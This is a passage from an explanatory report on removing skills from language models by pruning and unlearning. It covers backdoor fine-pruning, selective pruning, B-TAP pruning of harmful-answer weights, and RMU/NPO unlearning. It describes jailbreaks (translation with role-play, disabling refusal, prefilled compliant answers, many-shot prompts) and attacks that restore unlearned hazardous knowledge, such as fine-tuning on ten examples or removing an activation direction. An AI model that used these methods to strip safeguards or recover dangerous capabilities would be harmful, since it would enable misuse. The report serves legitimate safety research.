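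The pruning methods included Wanda, SparseGPT, Sheared LLaMA and two versions of Minitron. Sheared LLaMA and Minitron make small models by removing whole structures. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning.

| Method | What it deletes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
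| Minitron (depth) | Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron (width) | Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, heads and channels | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

When both were trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models outperformed the new models in every comparison, by 3.7 to 7.5 points. Learning from the retraining data can't account for this lead, since the new models learned from the same data. The new models needed about 250 billion tokens to roughly match the pruned ones. Starting from the surviving weights therefore helped about as much as training on another 200 billion tokens, the amount used to train the original model.

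A pruned model's lead over a new one depended on how much of the original was left. When the researchers deleted 81% of the model, the pruned model did about as well as one that started from random weights. For the depth version of Minitron, this meant keeping only two of 32 layers. Deleting scattered single weights preserved the most, and models pruned this way stayed about a point ahead of new models trained on five times as many tokens. Models that had lost whole layers fell behind. *Small LLMs* draws a general distinction between fine and coarse deletion, but Sheared LLaMA, which was pruned coarsely, also stayed slightly ahead.

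This suggests that deleting scattered individual weights behind a skill, even a large share of them, may leave a much better starting point for retraining that skill than deleting the same number of weights in whole blocks. However, the tests measured general ability, and the deletions weren't aimed at a particular skill.

### Deleting the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did aim at a particular concept. They took three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) and fine-tuned each for three epochs to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. The experiment then had four steps:

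1. Record how strongly each neuron responds to words for places and to other words.
2. Rank the neurons by the difference between the two averages.
3. Set the weights of the top half to zero.
4. Retrain the model on the labeling task for up to eight epochs, repeating the ranking along the way to see which neurons now respond to places.

They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the real names it finds. A perfect score is 1. As a control, they deleted a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2.

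| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability, then regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941. The results were similar when Lo and colleagues targeted the names of people.

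Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept reappeared. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons most tied to places, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and the fourth of the six layers held the most, with 20%. Neurons that picked up the concept had often responded to something related before. One that responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" in the original model also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. The network seems to have reused these neurons, although Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new roles are only loosely linked.

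The paper's figures imply that the deletion removed about 77% of the last layer's neurons and 47% of the fourth layer's. This explains part of the concept's move to earlier layers, since most of the neurons left to relearn it were there. The evidence of a move is even weaker for DistilGPT2, because one table puts 26% of the intact model's place neurons in its last layer and another puts 7% there.

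It is also doubtful that the deletion was specific to places. The 0.034 score covers all kinds of names, so DistilBERT had lost its ability to recognize people and organizations too. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the supposed place neurons. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't hold the concepts that matter for the task, but that would be a reason to expect less damage. More likely, random deletion also affected the model's input stage, which everything else depends on and the targeted deletion mostly spared. They report no random control for DistilBERT, so its collapse may have come from losing half the network rather than those particular neurons.

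The experiment also can't show whether the network reused what it had kept or learned the task afresh. Lo and colleagues retrained it on the same kind of data that had originally taught it the task, about 15,000 sentences with some 7,000 labeled place names. The original fine-tuning took three epochs, so recovering in two was not much faster. They ran no from-scratch control. The most useful one would have been a copy of DistilBERT that had never learned to label names, with the same neurons deleted and the same two epochs of training. If that copy had also reached about 0.915, pruning could have removed the labeling skill completely and the data could have taught it again.

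They also don't say whether the deleted weights stayed at zero during retraining. If those weights were free to change, some of the recovery may have come from the deleted neurons. The experiment does show that a small model can lose half its neurons and still quickly regain a narrow skill when it has the full training data for that skill.

### What slows recovery

The simplest obstacle to recovery is having too few weights left to represent the skill. No amount of training will then restore it. The nine-weight XOR network, for example, could not recover from a wrong deletion. In tests by Mittal and colleagues, VGG-16 recovered to only 41.5% after losing three-quarters of its filters.

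Pruning can also make a network harder to train. Training adjusts the early layers using an error signal that travels backward through the later ones. Each layer multiplies the signal, and a layer with many deleted weights tends to shrink it. If each of 20 layers passes on 70% of what it receives, the first layer gets $0.7^{20}$, or less than 0.1%, of the original signal and hardly changes. A network in which signals keep their size from layer to layer is said to have "dynamical isometry". This problem is smaller in language models because their layers add to a running total, which gives the error signal a direct path back.

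Deleting a neuron completely can even stop it from growing back. Suppose a neuron computes $a = \phi(w \cdot x)$ from its inputs $x$ and passes $va$ to the next layer. The gradients for its outgoing and incoming weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} \propto a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \propto v\,\phi'(w \cdot x)\,x$$

If $w$ and $v$ are both zero, and $\phi(0) = 0$ as in most language models, both gradients are zero and ordinary training never moves either weight. If only one is zero, the neuron can recover. Setting both to zero gives little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can replace the zeros with small random numbers, and the rest of the network may relearn the skill without that neuron.

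Scarce data has a larger measured effect. After Mittal and colleagues deleted a random half of VGG-16's filters, retraining on all the training images brought accuracy back to 67.0%, while retraining on a tenth of them brought it back to 56.9%.

### Where the comparison with dangerous skills breaks down

Mittal and colleagues had 1.3 million labeled images for retraining, and *Small LLMs* used 50 billion tokens of general text, but someone trying to restore a dangerous skill may have only a few documents. A few documents can't teach the whole skill, so the shortage is a serious obstacle if the skill is gone from the weights. If much of it remains, they may be enough to bring it back, and experiments on relearning after unlearning suggest that this is common.

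In other respects, restoring one skill is easier than repairing a pruned network, because a model with one skill carefully removed still has its grammar, reasoning and knowledge of neighboring subjects. A model that has lost half its weights has to regain some of everything it knew. The number of tokens an attacker would need could therefore be many thousands of times smaller than the 50 billion in *Small LLMs*.

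The standard of success also differs. An engineer would reject a pruned VGG-16 that had recovered to only 57% accuracy when the original had 69%, but someone who wants help with a weapon might be satisfied with a model that had regained the same share of its former ability.

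## Can pruning take out one skill and leave the rest?

Pruning can sharply weaken one skill while doing much less damage to others, but the results depend on the skill and the model. Researchers have had the most success with concepts in image models and with behaviors such as writing toxic comments or complying with harmful requests. Factual knowledge has been much harder to separate. In the most detailed study so far, the pruned models kept much of their understanding of harmful subjects, and a little fine-tuning brought back some of the harmful output.

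### Hidden triggers and idle neurons

An early attempt to remove a single behavior by pruning came from computer security. An attacker who supplies training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might work normally except that it labels stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reasoned that a backdoor might use neurons that do little on ordinary inputs. Their method runs the network on clean data, deletes the least active neurons and fine-tunes the rest on clean data.

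The defender needs no examples of the trigger, so this method uses a retain set but no forget set. However, it works only if the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use, so they added fine-tuning. In the best cases, the combination disabled the trigger completely and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

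Later tests were less favorable. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) reported that fine-pruning quickly lowered the accuracy of one of its traffic-sign classifiers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) tested newer ways of removing backdoors and found that the cleaned networks could relearn the trigger from very few examples.

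A language model usually learns a dangerous skill from the same training that teaches it everything else, so the neurons involved are probably also active on other text. Removing the skill therefore requires comparing how much each neuron matters on the forget set with how much it matters on the retain set.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made this comparison with a ratio. Each neuron $n$ gets the score

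$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In most of their experiments, importance was the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign. Most activations are close to zero most of the time, so a neuron that departs from zero is probably carrying information.

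Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on other text, while neuron B averages 2.0 on code and 2.5 on other text. A scores about 3 and B about 0.8. The method deletes A first, even though B is more active on code, because B is even more active on other text. The ratio can also be high for a neuron that does almost nothing on either kind of text. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a neuron that averages 0.003 on code and 0.0005 on other text scores 6.

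To remove coding ability, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of a model's feed-forward neurons (those outside the attention heads) at a time, in 50 steps. After each step, they recalculated every score on the partly pruned model, because deleting one neuron can make a backup more active. Rescoring catches some backups that a single round would miss, but not those that would take over only after further training.

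The forget set was computer programs, and the retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. Accuracy was the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. By the time OPT-6.7B had lost about 80% of its accuracy on code, it had lost about 20% of its accuracy on general text. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, the model lost about 35% of its accuracy on code.

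A 20% loss of general accuracy is large. In the same model, perplexity on general text doubled when perplexity on code rose 64-fold. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda raised perplexity much less. However, one wrong token can make a program fail, so a model may stop writing working programs long before it loses 80% of its next-token accuracy. Milder pruning might therefore be enough to disable coding, but we can't tell this from next-token accuracy.

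Some tasks were easier to separate than others. Pochinkov and Schoots could remove an image classifier's ability to recognize birds with little effect on other classes. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, presumably because programming languages have much in common. Separating dangerous virology from the rest of biology probably resembles the Python case more than the bird case.

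The largest gap between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on general text also varied by model, as the table shows in percentage points. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step.

| Model | Trained with dropout | Gap, feed-forward neurons deleted | Gap, attention neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
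| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Skills were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would create redundancy. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialized. The four families of models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that dropout is the cause.

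Toxic comments took much less pruning to remove. Pruning 6.5% of GPT-2 Large's attention neurons cut the share of its comments that were toxic from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised its perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, pruning 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons cut the toxic share from 1.5% to zero and lowered the model's MMLU score from 33.6 to 33.0. However, Llama-2-7B wrote few toxic comments even before pruning, so that test had few to prevent.

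Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesized that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behavior rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, citing the cost. The experiment by Lo and colleagues gives reason to doubt the hypothesis, because their small models lost half their neurons and regained a narrow skill within a few epochs of retraining.

### Skills that share neurons

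Selective pruning can also fail outright. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tested it on grade-school math and short Python tasks, using models with 2 to 70 billion weights. Pruning removed math skills and kept coding skills. When they tried to remove coding and keep math, the output became nonsensical after they pruned just 0.01% of the neurons. A collapse after so few deletions suggests that some of the deleted neurons were essential to everything the model did, as super weights are. They also examined two neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming terms, and both responded to numbers as well.

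Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's activity while the model is running instead of deleting the neuron:

1. Run the model on the forget set and the retain set, and record the mean and spread of each neuron's values on both. A small share of neurons, those with a large difference between the two means, are the ones to adjust.
2. While the model answers a prompt, check whether each such neuron's current value $v$ fits the forget set or the retain set better.
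3. If it fits the retain set better, leave it alone. Otherwise, replace it with $v'$, with a probability that rises the better the value fits the forget set.

The replacement is

$$v' = \mu_r - \frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}\,\sigma_r$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and spread on the forget set, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are those on the retain set. Suppose a neuron's values average 3 on code, with a spread of 1, and 0 on math, with a spread of 0.5. If the value is 4 while the model is writing code, it is one spread above the average for code. The method replaces it with −0.5, which is one spread below the average for math. The neuron now behaves roughly as it would on a math problem, and the change of direction is a deliberate penalty that disrupts coding further.

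Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, and it could not fully separate some skills. When Li and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to answer questions in German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, its performance in one or more other languages also fell significantly. A second method, Key Space Detection, considers all the neurons in a layer together. It records the range of values that the forget set produces. If a prompt's values all fall within that range, it stops the model and returns an error message. For most of the skills the researchers tested, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%.

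Both methods run alongside the model and don't change its weights, so the skill is still there, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. They may suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Removing concepts from image models

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, deleted weights from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. To remove the style of Van Gogh, they compared prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with plain prompts such as "a cat". They scored each weight with Wanda, which multiplies its size by the size of its input, and deleted it if it met two conditions:

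1. On the Van Gogh prompts, its score is among the top few percent of the weights that feed the same output.
2. Its score is higher on the Van Gogh prompts than on the plain ones.

The weight is the same in both cases, so the second condition is met when its input is larger on the Van Gogh prompts. Chavhan and colleagues combined the weights that met both conditions during the early steps, usually the first 10 of 50, because style and objects seem to take shape then. The combined set was about 0.12% of the model's weights.

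The number of images containing nudity fell from 796 to 47 across 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Chavhan and colleagues also removed ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a separate image classifier recognized the removed object in 1.7% of the images meant to show it, and still recognized the other objects in 85.9% of the images meant to show them.

Chavhan and colleagues then used an automated attack that searches for prompts that make the pruned model draw what was removed. It succeeded in 2.4% of attempts for Van Gogh's style (24.4% by a looser standard), 64.8% for nudity, and between zero and 34% for four objects, depending on the object. They argue that developers could distribute pruned models without worrying that someone would simply take the safeguard out. The model does contain no separate filter to remove, but these attacks changed only the prompt,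 and someone with the weights could also retrain the model.

### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

The most detailed study of pruning away a harmful behavior is Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. Their method, B-TAP, starts from SNIP's score, which is the weight $w$ times the gradient $g$ of the loss, but keeps its sign. If the loss measures how unlikely the model finds a harmful answer, deleting a weight changes it by approximately

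$$\delta L \approx -w\,g$$

For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, the change is +0.1. Deleting the weight makes the harmful answer less likely, so the weight was helping to produce that answer. If the gradient is +0.2 instead, the change is −0.1, and the weight was making that answer less likely. SNIP scores both weights 0.1 because it drops the sign. Under B-TAP, only the first would be a candidate for deletion.

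The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect harmful requests, along with answers written by a version of the same model that no longer refuses them.
2. List the weights that do the most to make those answers likely.
3. Score the weights again on ordinary instructions and list the most important ones, this time ignoring the sign.
4. Delete the weights that are on the harmful list but not on the useful one.

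In symbols, the deleted set is $S_{\text{harm}} \setminus S_{\text{useful}}$. The limit for the useful list was at least ten times that for the harmful list, but the useful list still covered less than 0.1% of the weights, so it protected only those with the greatest general importance. This left about 0.0005% of the model's weights to delete, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Orgad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, under several jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance and usefulness to the person asking. One jailbreak translated the requests into other languages and added role-play instructions. Pruning cut the average score under this jailbreak by more than 99% in all three models.

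The hardest test combined two attacks, one that disabled refusal inside the model and one that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. On requests from the same collection that had guided the pruning, the harmfulness score could fall by 91% to 96% with no more than a 10% loss of accuracy on trivia questions. A good deal of harmful output survived on a separate collection, where Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The separate test used settings chosen to preserve as much general ability as possible, so milder pruning may explain part of the difference.

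Llama also did badly when the prompt contained many invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With the longest of these prompts, pruning cut its score only from 0.425 to 0.239, and at one shorter length the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original. Jin and colleagues found that in-context learning survives fairly heavy pruning, so the examples may have made up for some of the deleted weights.

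### Transfer between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP finds separate weights for each kind of harm or weights that all of them share. They chose weights using only one category of request, such as writing malware, and removed any requests that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Pruning with one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, which included hate speech, adult content, physical harm and violations of privacy. The weights chosen for different kinds of harm also overlapped much more with one another than with those chosen for trivia questions.

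They interpret this as evidence that one mechanism underlies many kinds of harmful content. The shared weights might instead support complying with a forbidden request, whatever its subject. The answers used for pruning all came from models that had been made to comply, so weights that distinguish compliance from refusal would have scored highly in every category. Either mechanism would produce similar results in these tests.

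Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. In the first, deleting the same number of random weights from each matrix, with similar magnitudes, had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. This is a weak test, because models of this size barely change when they lose such a tiny share of their weights at random. The second control kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next-ranked group. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the gap was widest under the strongest attacks. In Llama, it damaged instruction-following more than the original deletions did.

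The weights that B-TAP deletes can't be everything behind harmful answers, because the next group of weights also matters. The tiny share of deleted weights also doesn't show that the ability is stored in a tiny part of the model. A model can't write without a super weight, but that weight doesn't contain all of the model's language ability.

Orgad and colleagues also tried deleting only the chosen weights within a limited band of layers. For refusal, a band covering 11% to 16% of the layers was enough to reproduce the full effect. The weights relevant to harmful answers are few but widely scattered across layers. In Llama, no band covering a quarter of the layers or less came close to the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough.

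### The effect of safety training

How well pruning can remove harmful answers while sparing other skills also depends on how developers trained the model. When Orgad and colleagues left refusal in place and supplied only the opening words of the answer, pruning cut harmful answers by at most 47.5% in the pretrained version of Llama, which had had no safety training. It cut them by 92.2% in the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both figures come from pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the reduction was large in both the pretrained version (93.5%) and the trained one (96.3%). The pretrained Qwen models already refused many requests, perhaps because their training data contained examples of refusal.

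Some of these reductions are extra refusals, so tests with refusal disabled are more informative. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved in those tests under two limits on the loss of trivia accuracy, measured relative to the original model. OLMo-3-7B appears three times because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favor better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers.

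| Model | Up to 10% loss | Up to 20% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (no explicit safety training) | 26.5% | 39.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, preference training | 36.6% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 95.6% |

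Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds a tendency to refuse and later gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a smaller, more separate set. The 20% column fits this well. In the 10% column, however, the three OLMo versions are nearly indistinguishable, so the improvement after preference training appears only if the model is allowed to lose more than a tenth of its trivia accuracy. Orgad and colleagues also say they would need a controlled experiment to determine which part of the training is responsible.

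Skills seem easier to separate in larger models. In the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They could with 7 billion weights, though with significant side effects, and separation was easiest with 14 or 32 billion. Pochinkov and Schoots also found skills harder to separate in smaller models. If the trend continues, pruning may be more precise in today's much larger open-weight models, but neither study tested one.

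### Factual knowledge and side effects

Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to factual recall to check whether it could isolate any ability. They used the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions to choose which weights to prune, then measured trivia accuracy and harmful answers at various pruning levels. Both fell roughly in proportion in all three models. The researchers infer that factual recall relies on mechanisms that many other abilities share.

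This contrast is important for dangerous capabilities that consist largely of knowledge. But trivia questions cover almost every subject, so the result doesn't show whether the facts of one narrow field could be separated from the rest. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a model that has forgotten many facts will write less useful harmful answers even if the two abilities depend on separate weights.

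Removing harmful answers also affected other behavior. Losses on standard tests were fairly small. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. But pruning also changed how the models responded to harmless requests that resemble ones they had learned to refuse. When Orgad and colleagues asked for ordinary financial advice, the pruned Llama refused 70.1% of the time, up from 2.3% before pruning. The Qwen models still usually answered, but the smaller one apologized first in 73% of cases, which it had never done before. A retain set of general instructions did not preserve the models' normal responses to financial questions.

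### Producing harmful content and knowing about it

A model can use its knowledge of harm to write malware, refuse to write it, explain why it is dangerous, or recognize a request for it. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights for producing harmful answers and measured the effect on the other abilities. The pruned models refused almost everything that touched on harm, so for most of these tests the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer to get past the refusal.

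| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognized | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refusals to explain, without supplied words | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

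Orgad and colleagues understate the loss of explanation and detection when they call it minimal. After pruning, Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen's explanations lost more than a point on a five-point scale. The broader distinction still holds, because both models largely stopped producing harmful answers but could usually recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. The weights chosen for the different abilities also barely overlapped.

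Much of the knowledge was still there for fine-tuning to draw on. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the original and pruned models on 30 harmful examples, and the pruned models partly regained the ability to write harmful answers. Their automatic classifier probably exaggerated the recovery. When asked to design a tool for producing fake reviews, the original Llama gave a full specification and scored 0.95. The pruned one wrote only one sentence describing such a tool, but still scored 0.81. In another case, both models were asked for a poem praising a genocide. The pruned model wrote a poem condemning it, which scored higher than the original model's poem of praise.

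They therefore asked another language model to rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, from 1 to 10. The median for the original models was 9. The pruned models received low ratings more often, because many of their answers had the format of a harmful answer but little usable content. The ability had not fully recovered, but the experiment used only 30 examples. An attacker with the weights could use many more, and the experiment doesn't show how much more of the ability would return.

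Even harmless fine-tuning restored some harmfulness in the largest pruned model. After training on ordinary instructions, the original 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.224 for harmfulness and the pruned version scored 0.153, a reduction of only 32%. For Llama, the reduction was 88%.

A related experiment shows more directly that deleting weights does not always prevent relearning. Models fine-tuned to give one kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, sometimes start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights linked to one such kind of advice, then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of it. The bad behavior spread to other subjects much less than in an unpruned model. But the pruned model learned to give the bad advice as well as the unpruned one did, even on the prompts used to choose which weights to delete.

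Deletion carries another risk for open-weight models, because research from 2026 indicates that the positions of deleted weights can themselves leak information.

How much protection pruning gives therefore depends on the type of harm. The harm from hate speech is mostly in the text itself, so disabling the model's ability to write it removes much of the danger as long as the weights stay unchanged. With weapons, the danger is more in the information. Orgad and colleagues tested openly harmful requests, but someone could instead ask a series of ordinary technical questions, and a model that has lost only the ability to write harmful answers may still know how to answer them.

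## Why do unlearned capabilities return after fine-tuning?

Most researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model fine-tune it until it does badly on a forget set, rather than deleting weights. A little more fine-tuning, often on harmless text, usually undoes the unlearning. The best-supported explanation is that unlearning trains the model to block the knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights. Pruning does remove weights, so further training has to make up for what was lost.

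### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, with small steps that raise the loss on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This training lowers the logarithm of a probability, which has no lower limit, so it has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that in a simple classifier, each step pushes at constant strength even on examples the model has already forgotten. In their tests on a language model, general ability soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

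Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This quantity can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the text's current probability to its original probability. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the text has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Training therefore makes smaller updates on text the model has already become less likely to produce. On TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of the data, while NPO gave reasonable results when removing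 50%.

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Write $h(x)$ for the activity at a chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ for the original model's activity there, $u$ for a fixed random direction and $c$ for a fixed size. RMU minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

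The first term pushes activity on hazardous text toward a meaningless pattern that later layers can't use. The second, the retain term, keeps activity on other text unchanged. Researchers usually add a retain term to gradient ascent and NPO as well.

None of these objectives has a term for what happens if someone trains the model further, and none rewards erasing the knowledge over hiding it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey covering work up to mid-2026, points out that gradient ascent takes a new path instead of retracing the original training backward, and that this path leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The survey concludes that no method it reviewed produces the equivalent of a model trained without the forget set.

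### Recovery from ten examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training. It tested several ways of recovering knowledge of hazardous topics from three versions of Zephyr-7B, one treated with RMU, one with NPO and one trained to refuse questions on those topics. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, except in the last row.

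| | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| One direction of activity removed per layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| 0.9% to 2.4% of weights deleted | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| MMLU, no attack | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The retain set covers permitted material such as general biology, so ten examples from it could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions on hazardous biology. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely. RMU did the least harm to general knowledge and was also the easiest to reverse.

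The method in the third row involves no training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activity of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text, found the average difference at each layer, and removed it while the model ran. For RMU, this alone restored the full score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Łucki and colleagues used SNIP to find weights in unlearned models that mattered on hazardous text but not on MMLU, and deleted them. This restored some hazardous knowledge, presumably because the weights that now mattered most on hazardous text were the ones that blocked it. In an ordinary model, the same procedure should damage hazardous knowledge. The effect depends on what the model does with hazardous text when the weights are scored.

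### Recovery from loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on publicly available information could restore unlearned knowledge. They unlearned hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles, after checking that these answered none of the test questions. GPT-4 scored the model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the average to 1.67, and unlearning with NPO reduced it to 1. After fine-tuning on the general paragraphs, the averages rose to 5.2 and 5.08 respectively.

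These scores reflect how relevant an answer is to the question. An unlearned model that writes gibberish scores very low, and its score may rise a lot just because it writes coherently about viruses again. The scores therefore probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned.

A second experiment avoids this problem by checking for an exact string. Hu and colleagues made a small model forget ten of the TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions about those authors that never mentioned one book by each. When the unlearning had been light, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

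### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Related text always leaves some doubt about whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out from the new material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to settle this. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events in the twentieth century. The test has four steps:

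1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Split them at random into five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model improves on the fifth group, those facts must already have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original's to get a recovery rate. They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, every recovery rate was at least 88%. Much stronger unlearning with RMU ruined performance on permitted material and still didn't stop the facts from returning.

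The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because guessing on these multiple-choice questions already scores about 25%. If the original model scores 60% and the retrained one 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. But the retrained model has regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The test could also miss remaining knowledge if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. And the test doesn't work for skills such as coding, which nobody can divide into independent pieces.

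### Gauss-Newton unlearning

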